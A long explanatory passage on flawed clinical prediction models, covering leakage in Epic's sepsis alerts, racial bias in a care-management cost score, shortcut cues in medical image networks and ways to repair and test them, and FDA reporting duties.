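The University of Michigan had already paused its alerts once, in April 2020, because nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.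 Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the additional alerts may have been accurate, but the study did not measure their accuracy.

After the pause, version 1 triggered alerts at Michigan again until the hospital replaced it in November 2024, nine months after the university's own researchers had published the timing test. STAT's 2026 article *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that other hospitals turned the alerts off because there were too many, but its opening doesn't name those hospitals. It is not publicly known whether any hospital stopped using version 1 because of leakage.

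Hospitals that kept the alerts had some evidence to support that decision. In a randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patets got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the warnings, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic (2021) publicised the result that September. The alerts in Cleveland went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so they may have sped up the delivery of drugs that a doctor already had in mind. An alert can be useful in this way even if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion, but an early warning is meant to detect sepsis before a doctor suspects it. Kamran and colleagues also cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

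### What Epic changed

By October 2022, STAT had obtained Epic documents on a new version of the sepsis model. STAT's *Epic overhauls sepsis model amid scrutiny* (2022) reports that Epic now recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, and that Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

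STAT presented the redesign as a result of its own investigations. But in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said it had begun developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and had released it to customers in August 2022. If the February date is right, the study cannot have prompted the redesign, but it could have influenced the last 14 months of work. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to November 2022. A gradual release might explain the discrepancy.

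Whichever date is used, Epic had released a repaired model to customers more than a year before anyone published the timing test that exposed the old model's fault. A developer that knows its model's inputs can fix such a fault without waiting for outsiders to measure the harm.

Reducing the influence of antibiotic orders addresses the leakage directly, while training on local data addresses variation between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common. Local training does not prevent leakage, because a model trained on one hospital's records can learn its doctors' ordering habits.

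The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international standard that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers who apply it to hospital records count an infection as suspected if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Unlike a billing code, this gives each case a time of onset, but it also makes the label depend on what the doctor did. A patient with sepsis whom nobody suspects or treats is labelled as not having it, in both training and testing. The skin cancer models trained on biopsy decisions had a similar defect.

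Epic also replaced the logistic regression with a large set of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trees can capture combinations of symptoms that the regression could not, but they are much harder to interpret because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Dutta and colleagues report that the inputs still include medication and procedures, and that Epic shares the full details of the model's development only with customers. Outsiders can therefore no longer judge the role of antibiotics from a list of coefficients and have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

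### Repeating the timing test on version 2

Two groups have published such tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each trained version 2 on their own data and switched it on. The researchers calculated the AUROC from scores before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then recalculated it from scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

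| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The earlier cut-off lowered version 2's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in the 2024 test. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on what doctors have already ordered.

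The new scores of 0.80 to 0.90 are not directly comparable with the old 0.47. The 2024 test covered people admitted to hospital, while the new one also includes visits to the emergency department. Most emergency patients go home within hours and are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Version 1, running silently in the background on the same encounters, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 in the older study. This suggests that the new study's mix of patients and definition of sepsis raise any model's score. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer, and version 2 did better at every site, including before the first order.

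This study is also open to doubt because staff could see the alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders help define a case of sepsis, so the model could partly cause the outcome it predicts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 silently. They ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They concluded that performance did not fall significantly before treatment. They timed sepsis in three ways, so their results need a closer look.

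Under Sepsis-3, they timed sepsis onset from the first culture or antibiotic order. Discarding scores from after those orders therefore removes almost nothing, so the unchanged AUROC of 0.89 is little evidence about leakage. Their version of SEP-1, the American standard for reporting hospital quality, is more informative because it times onset from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Under that definition, the AUROC was 0.94 and fell only slightly when they discarded scores from after a blood culture or antibiotic order.

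However, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors order lactate early, often before anything else, so the drop could reflect leakage from a source that Epic did not remove. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This area tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients being compared. The cut-off may therefore have changed which patients were included as well as which scores, possibly by excluding healthy patients who would not be tested for lactate.

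Epic seems to have removed most of the leakage, but the lactate result is the main reason to think some may remain. A paired test would be more conclusive. Epic, or a hospital able to run the model on altered records, could delete the orders and medication from past cases, recalculate the scores and see which patients' alerts disappear. Timing tests can't measure how version 2 performs on patients with sepsis whom doctors never treated, because the Sepsis-3 definition excludes them. Doctors would have to review a sample of records by hand to find out.

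### Too many alerts, and two versions in use

A model without leakage can still produce too many false alerts. If the four health systems set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged would not have sepsis. The burden is heavier for staff who respond to individual alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that these staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

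The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and without a count, so the researchers excluded them. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well recognise many of the early cases without help, but hospitals should know that the model does not help detect them.

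Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, raise a more basic objection to the good results. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They first evaluated it using each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every true one. But clinicians can't select scores this way during a patient's stay, because they don't know when sepsis will begin.

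They then went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. Training on local data would probably have helped. In the four-system study, where the hospitals had trained on their own data, the AUROC for individual scores was between 0.75 and 0.85 when the researchers looked 12 hours ahead. But that study's test before the first order used only each patient's highest score, so its reassuring result comes from the more generous method.

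Hospitals often deal with excess alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this after finding that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same muting and saw the AUROC fall to 0.53, because early false alarms blocked alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with the muting on.

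Even so, version 2 is clearly the better product. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Version 1 had flagged 18% of hospitalised patients at Michigan and caught 33% of cases. The comparison unfairly favours version 2, because most of the Massachusetts patients were emergency visitors who went home. But among patients admitted through the emergency department, version 2 still caught 69% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 18, although it flagged 36% of those patients.

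In August 2025, about three years after the release of version 2, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The recommendation to train locally may have slowed adoption, because a hospital has to assemble its own data and test the trained model before it can switch.

The delay weakens a defence Epic has since made. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. It did, but those results are the relevant ones for an organisation still running version 1. Epic could shorten the delay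 by setting a date to end support for that version.

Neither 2026 study of locally trained models measured whether patients lived longer. It is also not publicly known whether any hospital has reviewed the cases that version 1 missed. A review would come too late to treat those patients, since sepsis runs its course within days or weeks, but it could show whether staff had waited because of a low score.

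### Choosing a different target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a care management score, which health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The score came from a commercial product already in use, which press reports soon identified as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Removing an input would not have repaired the score, because it predicted what a patient's care would cost and health systems read that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

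The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients at the same level of need because they had less access to care, and the model correctly predicted that spending on them would remain lower.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions, and full treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. One gets full treatment, but the other has trouble getting appointments and receives only $6,000 worth of care. A model that predicts costs perfectly scores them at $10,000 and $6,000, so a programme that admits everyone above $8,000 excludes the second patient. The model needs no information about race to produce this result. According to Government Technology, a trade magazine, the researchers noted that cost looks like an effective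 stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, that means 465 Black patients instead of 177. If the number of places stayed the same, 288 other patients who had qualified because of their spending would lose their places to sicker patients.

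Obermeyer and colleagues tried a new target that included more than future cost, and bias fell by 84% in that example. A model that predicts the number of chronic conditions would give the two patients above the same score. But a health target can still be unfair, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills. A model trained to predict recorded illness can therefore underrate her, and Sepsis-3 has the same weakness.

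New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, one day after the study came out (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Optum was reportedly recalibrating the product, according to *A Tyranny of Algorithms*, an ICD10monitor commentary for medical coders.

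Recalibrating could mean anything from adjusting the scores to choosing a new target, and none of these reports shows that the version with 84% less bias ever reached a customer. That figure comes from an experiment and should not be quoted as an improvement in Impact Pro. A health system that uses this or a similar score can check its own copy by comparing how ill Black and White patients with equal scores are.

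## Correcting a trained model and testing the correction

Outsiders can test how Epic's second sepsis model behaves, but they cannot see exactly how Epic changed it. Researchers have fully described other repairs, including an early case involving asthma, but most of these were to research models.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

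The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. It had learned from the same data and probably contained the same pattern, but nobody could interpret the network. The researchers could have corrected only the asthma pattern, but they chose to use logistic regression on patients instead because the network might contain other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed.

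Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, and colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They also presented a more accurate kind of readable model, an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each input's contribution to the prediction can follow a curve of any shape, and a doctor can look at its graph. Some terms combine two inputs, and these can be shown on a coloured grid. When researchers fitted such a model to the pneumonia data from the original study, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and doctors could see this directly.

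Doctors could also edit the asthma term without changing the rest of the model. Suppose the term is -0.5, which multiplies the odds of death by 0.61. A patient whose other terms give a risk of 10% then has a predicted risk of 6.3%. Setting the term to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and setting it to +0.3 raises it to 13%.

The edit needs no new data, but it needs medical judgement because the records do not show how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care. Zero is a cautious guess and could still be too low. The developer should also edit the term after fitting the model, because deleting asthma from the inputs beforehand can let the fitting procedure move the same misleading effect to a related input, such as wheezing.

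### Repairs for image models

A network that works from pixels has no equivalent of the asthma term to edit, but its developer can change the images, part of the network or the whole network. The table lists the main repairs roughly in order of how much they change.

| Repair | What changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or mask the input | The images | The location of the cue |
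| Edit a readable model | One term | Medical judgement about the right value |
| Retrain the last layer | The final set of weights | Data in which the cue and the diagnosis are unrelated |
| Suppress an internal direction | The network's internal activity | Examples with and without the cue |
| Retrain the network | Potentially every weight | Rebalanced, edited or new training data |

### Cropping and masking

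A mask m has the value 1 over the cue and 0 everywhere else. For each pixel, the network receives

x′ = x × (1 − m)

so the cue turns black and the rest of the image is unchanged. Cropping cuts away everything outside a chosen frame, and it worked well for the inked moles in Heidelberg. Both methods require somebody to find the cue in every image, including those the clinic takes after the repair.

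Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tried to draw masks automatically. They made heat maps of an internal signal associated with the cue and turned the brightest areas into a mask. They scored each mask by dividing the area it shared with the true cue by the total area covered by either, so a perfect mask would score 1. For a timestamp on images of the digestive tract, the best score was 0.68. For a black circular frame around skin lesions, no mask scored above 0.16. The networks responded only to the frame's inner edge, so such a mask would leave most of the frame in the picture.

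A mask can also cover part of the evidence, such as when ink runs across a mole. The mask's shape can reveal what it covers, so a model can use a ruler-shaped gap as a cue just as it used the ruler. Some cues, such as a difference in brightness between scanners, have no location to mask.

Restricting a network to the right organ doesn't guarantee that it uses the right evidence either. In *Mask of Truth*, experiments that hid different parts of medical images gave strong evidence of shortcut learning on chest X-rays. A glaucoma model's performance on retinal photographs gave no sign of it, but the researchers warned that a network can still use the wrong feature within the correct region.

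### Retraining the last layer

Most image networks compute a long list of internal features and then combine them in a last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The developer freezes the features and fits new weights using data in which the cue does not predict the diagnosis. Of the 1,000 invented lesion images, only 40 showed a malignant lesion without a ruler, the rarest of the four combinations of ruler and diagnosis. A balanced set could include 40 images of each combination, 160 in total. Half the lesions in each class would then have a ruler, so relying on rulers would no longer help the model predict the diagnosis.

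Retraining only the last layer is quick, but it works only if the network already has features for the disease. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares it with retraining the whole network. In one experiment, a network had to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.5% on the combination of cues it handled worst. Retraining the last layer on images with altered backgrounds and watermarks raised that figure to 95.7%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 98.2%.

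In another experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four inserted cues, and its accuracy on the worst combination was 0%. Retraining the last layer raised this only to 19%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71%. The bird network had started from one trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so it already had features that described birds. The cat-and-dog network had learned from scratch on images where the cues were enough, so it never developed good features for the animals, and new weights in the last layer could not make up for their absence.

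Balanced data can also be impossible to collect. Each of the four cues matched the animal in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The expected number of images in which all four cues were misleading is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so there were probably none. Alavi avoided this problem by editing the images, which is easy when the researcher has inserted the cues but much harder with real scans.

### Suppressing an internal direction

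A network's activity on one image is a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. If images with rulers tend to lie to one side of images without them, the line from the average of one group to the average of the other gives a direction associated with rulers. Let h be that direction, scaled to length 1, and a the network's activity on a new image. The developer replaces a with

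a′ = a − λh

and chooses λ so that the activity along h equals the average for images without a ruler. If this average is 2 and the new image measures 7, λ is 5. The rest of the network then works from a′, without any retraining. Researchers also use this kind of edit on language models.

It needs only example images labeled for whether the cue is present, and it can handle cues without a location, such as brightness. But a direction associated with the cue may also carry information about the disease. When Pahde and colleagues removed the direction for the black frame from one skin lesion network, its accuracy on images without the frame fell from 85% to 42%. When they removed the direction only for images that seemed to contain the frame, accuracy on images without it was 84%.

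Even this selective version, which removed the bad signal but did not train the network to use a better one, raised accuracy on images with the frame from 25% to only 59%.

### Reveal2Revise

Reveal2Revise, a procedure from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, combines detection and repair. It first appeared in *Reveal to Revise* (2023), and Pahde and colleagues extended it in 2025. The developer repeats its four steps until the results are satisfactory.

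1. Reveal the cue. Software groups the images of one diagnosis by which internal features most affected the output, and people examine the unusual groups. With melanoma, one such group contained images with rulers.
2. Model the cue. The developer finds its internal direction, ranks all images by how strongly they activate it, and has people check the top of the list. Each newly found example improves the next estimate of the direction. This exposed rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed.
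3. Revise the model. The developer suppresses the direction or briefly retrains the network with a penalty for using the cue.
4. Re-evaluate. The developer tests the model on images without the cue and again with the cue added to images of every diagnosis.

The first step can fail when a cue is very common. In a test on electrocardiograms, the researchers added static noise to half the records of one heart condition. The affected records formed a group, but the group did not look unusual because the model routinely relied on the noise. Another grouping method did reveal the cue. People must also decide whether an unusual group shows a spurious cue or a rare but valid sign of disease.

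The penalty in the third step can act on a marked area of the image or on the internal direction:

loss = classification error + λ (gradient with respect to the pixels × m)²

loss = classification error + λ (gradient with respect to the internal activity · h)²

A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel or an internal feature changes slightly. The first penalty therefore discourages the network from responding to pixels under the mask, and the second discourages it from responding to changes along the cue's direction. If λ is too small, the network keeps using the cue, and if it is too large, the network may also stop using valid evidence.

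For their main tests, Pahde and colleagues added a cue to some training images of one diagnosis: a black frame to 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp to 10% of images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to 10% of X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The table gives accuracy when every test image had the cue. ResNet50 and the vision transformer are two common network designs.

| Network and repair | Skin lesions | Digestive tract | Chest X-rays |
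|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no repair | 28% | 62% | 44% |
| ResNet50, direction suppressed | 59% | 92% | 76% |
| ResNet50, penalty on the direction | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| Vision transformer, no repair | 27% | 42% | 25% |
| Vision transformer, direction suppressed | 30% | 43% | 32% |
| Vision transformer, penalty on the direction | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| Vision transformer, penalty on the marked area | 59% | 54% | not tested |

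For ResNet50, the penalty on the direction worked well. Accuracy on images without the cue hardly changed, going from 87% to 86% for skin lesions. The same penalty barely helped the vision transformer, even though its measured sensitivity to the direction fell to zero in all three tests. Checking only that internal measure would have made the repair look successful. The transformer could evidently still use the cue in a way that the direction did not capture.

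These were research models, and the researchers knew exactly which cue to look for. They also found real cues (rulers, plasters and pacemakers), but they measured the repairs on inserted cues, which are easier to label and test. There is no public record of a manufacturer using Reveal2Revise to repair a product already on sale.

### Retraining to separate the cue from the disease

The simplest way to retrain the whole network is to rebalance the training data so that rare combinations of cue and diagnosis appear more often and the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. More elaborate methods also try to keep information about the cue out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis.

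In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared ten training methods, including ordinary training. Their networks reduced each image to two small sets of numbers, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the cue. Several methods added a penalty for any statistical dependence D between the two:

loss = classification error + λ D(z₁, z₂)

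One test used chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue. The researchers selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. They then tested the networks on the original test set and on a set with the relationship reversed. They also checked how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from z₁, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

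| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, relationship reversed | Sex identified from z₁ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

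Adversarial training rewards the network when a second classifier fails to identify the cue. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence and are zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent.

Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between training runs, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer the more complicated methods on these figures. But rebalancing left more information about sex in z₁, which the model might use if it were later changed. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans with an artificial noise pattern. When the relationship was reversed, the combination scored 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.74 for ordinary training.

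All these methods need a label for the cue on every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, but rarely whether an X-ray shows a particular cable or marker. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that avoids most of this labelling. It trains a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the cue, then trains a "student" on the full data and penalises it for departing from the teacher's predictions, both at the output and at intermediate layers. In many of the paper's tests, the student did about as well as a network trained on data without the cue. But if the people who chose the small set overlooked a cue in it, the teacher can pass that cue on to the student.

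A developer can also train on edited copies of the images, with the cue added or removed at random. The edits must leave signs of the disease intact. In an experiment on bird images, Alavi randomised the backgrounds, then replaced the bird with one of the other type in 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 93% to 63%. An editing tool that sometimes erases a tumour along with the ruler could reduce accuracy in a similar way, so a specialist should check a random sample of the edited images.

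New data from other hospitals is the most expensive option. It helps only if the cue and the diagnosis are less closely related there. Merging datasets can also create a new cue, as it did in Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray study. More records of the same kind would not have helped the model that misjudged asthma, because other hospitals also gave asthmatic patients extra care.

### Hospital signatures in pathology images

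Many developers now start from a large pretrained model instead of training their own. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for finding shortcuts in such models, warns that one fault in the pretrained model can spread to many later uses. Pathology is an example, because laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard and colleagues (2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. They detected the signatures by training networks to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide. The networks did this easily, even after standard methods had been used to even out the colours. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also differed between hospitals, so a research model could appear to predict a patient's prognosis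 from the tissue when it was partly relying on the hospital's signature. The researchers proposed keeping each hospital's slides entirely in either the training data or the test data, which makes the test more reliable but leaves the signature in the images.

The problem persists in larger models. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pretrained pathology models on images from 34 medical centres and found that technical differences between centres affected all of them, some much more than others. Choosing a better model and correcting its features afterwards considerably reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. It is not publicly known how many pathology products in clinical use are built on these models, or whether their makers have tested for hospital signatures.

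### Removing one cue when there are several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. One of their benchmarks contains composite pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object predict the type of car. Alavi later tested a well-known repair method on this benchmark. The method removed the loss of accuracy from misleading backgrounds but increased the loss from misleading objects to 16 percentage points.

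Part of the reason is that cues can cancel each other's errors. Suppose a skin lesion model adds up three pieces of evidence, with a strength of 1.0 for the lesion itself, 0.8 for the ruler and 1.5 for ink. A benign mole has ink beside it but no ruler. The lesion and the missing ruler both point to "benign", and the ink points to "malignant":

1.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3

The total favours "benign", so the model is right. If the developer removes the ruler's influence, the total becomes 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model raises a false alarm. The weight on ink is unchanged, but the ruler no longer offsets it.

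The repair still helps in the worst case. For a benign mole with both ink and a ruler, the sum rises from −1.3 to −0.5, which is still wrong but closer to correct. The developer would do better to remove the ink cue first, because the evidence from the lesion (1.0) then outweighs the ruler (0.8) in every case. Alavi proves that in a simple additive model, removing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of cues but can lower it on others.

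The bird photographs followed this pattern. Removing the influence of the background reduced accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the influence of the watermark reduced accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing both raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2%.

The same thing can happen with medical images. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger from older people by their brain scans. In the training data, age group was strongly correlated with sex and with the study that supplied the scan. The table gives accuracy when those correlations held and when they were reversed.

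| Training method | Same relationships | Relationships reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 27.2% |
| Designed for one cue | 74.4% | 45.7% |
| Rebalancing for both cues | 91.8% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X, designed for several cues | 84.2% | 82.8% |

The method designed for one cue did worse than guessing once the relationships were reversed. MIMM-X did best, but its accuracy on chest X-rays with two cues fell from 86% to 70%. MIMM-X also requires the developer to name every cue in advance.

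A study of knee X-rays suggests how difficult that can be. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee cannot show. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critique of how people describe AI, notes that the bean predictions came with heat maps that were just as spurious.

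Nobody intended to use these research models on patients. The researchers traced the predictions to several confounders, so covering a single marker would not have fixed the models, and they reported that preprocessing could not simply remove the features involved. Other developers could use the same method as a check. If a network can predict patients' diets from a set of X-rays, the images contain enough information about hospitals and patients to support many other spurious predictions.

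### A protocol for testing the repair

The developer should decide what counts as failure before running any tests, because it is otherwise tempting to call any improvement a success. A lower score on the old test set should not count as failure by itself, because that test rewarded the model for using the cue. For example, MIMM-X scored 12 percentage points below ordinary training on brain scans with the original relationships, but 56 points above it on scans with those relationships reversed.

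The developer first repeats the original paired test, running the old and repaired models on the same cases with and without the cue. These cases should have played no part in the repair. The developer should record the change in the score and the number of cases that cross the alarm threshold. In one of Alavi's experiments with eight cues, a test that counted only changed classifications found none of the cues in three of five runs, because the other seven cues usually outweighed the one being tested. A test based on scores found all eight.

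The repair fails if the cue still changes the scores more than a harmless edit of the same size does, or if it still pushes more patients over the threshold than the agreed limit. The test also needs enough cases, because even if adding ink changes the classification of none of 107 moles, the true rate of changed classifications could still be almost 3%. A repair that fails the paired test has failed even if the heat map looks reassuring or the internal sensitivity is low, as the vision transformer showed.

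**2. Search for replacement cues.** The developer repeats the original search on the repaired model and runs paired tests for every other known cue, separately and in combination. For a skin lesion model with rulers and ink as cues, the developer compares images with neither, with only one and with both. Software can also help find unexpected links. *RoentMod* describes a generator that adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When existing models were run on the altered images, their predicted probabilities of other diseases also rose. A radiologist has to judge which of these increases are reasonable, since some diseases look alike or occur together.

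The repair fails if the model makes significantly more errors than before on any clinically important combination, even if it makes fewer errors on average. The developer then has to correct the second cue as well, starting with whichever cue has the largest effect.

**3. Measuring performance on the affected subgroups.** For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the most important group is patients without a chest drain, because they are still untreated. Suppose the old model finds 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without, and the repaired model finds 75% and 60%. The gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 15, but only because the model now misses more cases with a drain. The repair fails if sensitivity in patients without a drain stays below the level the hospital needs, however small the gap becomes. It also fails if false alarms in that group rise beyond what staff can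 handle.

The test needs enough untreated patients. If there are only 20 and the model finds 12 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A developer that has repaired a model for these patients should collect more cases before claiming that the repair worked.

**4. Testing at new sites.** The developer runs the repaired model at hospitals that supplied no data for training or repair, and keeps the alarm threshold fixed. The repair fails if sensitivity or specificity falls below the agreed minimum at any site, even if the average across sites is acceptable. A hospital that plans to set its own threshold should choose it using one group of local patients and test it on another.

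A failure in any of the first three tests still counts, even if the model does well at new sites. The pneumonia model could easily have passed the new-site test, because asthmatic patients would have had low death rates at any hospital that gave them intensive care. A paired test would have exposed the fault, since adding asthma to a patient's record lowered the predicted risk. If a model may depend on doctors' orders, the developer should also repeat the timing test and count only scores from before the first order.

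If the repaired model fails any of the four tests, the warning, restriction or withdrawal that applied to the old version should stay in force.

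## Reporting the fault and getting a changed model authorised

After a repaired model passes its tests, its developer must still determine whether the law requires it to report the old fault to a regulator and whether it may release the new version without fresh approval. In the United States and the European Union, medical device developers often do not have to report a spurious cue found in a study but usually need a new review for a retrained network, so repairing a fault can involve more paperwork than leaving it alone.

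### When a finding must be reported

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer must file a report within 30 days of receiving information that reasonably suggests its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. The information can come from any source, including a published study.

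Spurious cues fit these definitions badly. A malfunction is a failure to meet the product's specifications, which include the claims on its label, or to perform as intended. In the invented collapsed lung example, the model's brochure claimed a sensitivity of 88%. The model has that sensitivity, so it meets its specification even though it misses 8 of the 20 patients without a chest drain. A regulator could reply that the model doesn't perform as intended, because it was meant to find untreated patients, but the manufacturer has an argument for not reporting the fault.

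The injury must also be serious, meaning that it is life-threatening, causes more than trivial permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent such damage. The Heidelberg ink study found at least 41 extra false alarms in photographs but did not identify anyone who had lost a mole because of one. Even if it had, a manufacturer could call a small scar trivial, though it could not say the same of a melanoma missed because of a cue.

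American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. A university group that finds a cue in somebody else's product has no duty to report it, though anyone may send the FDA a voluntary report.

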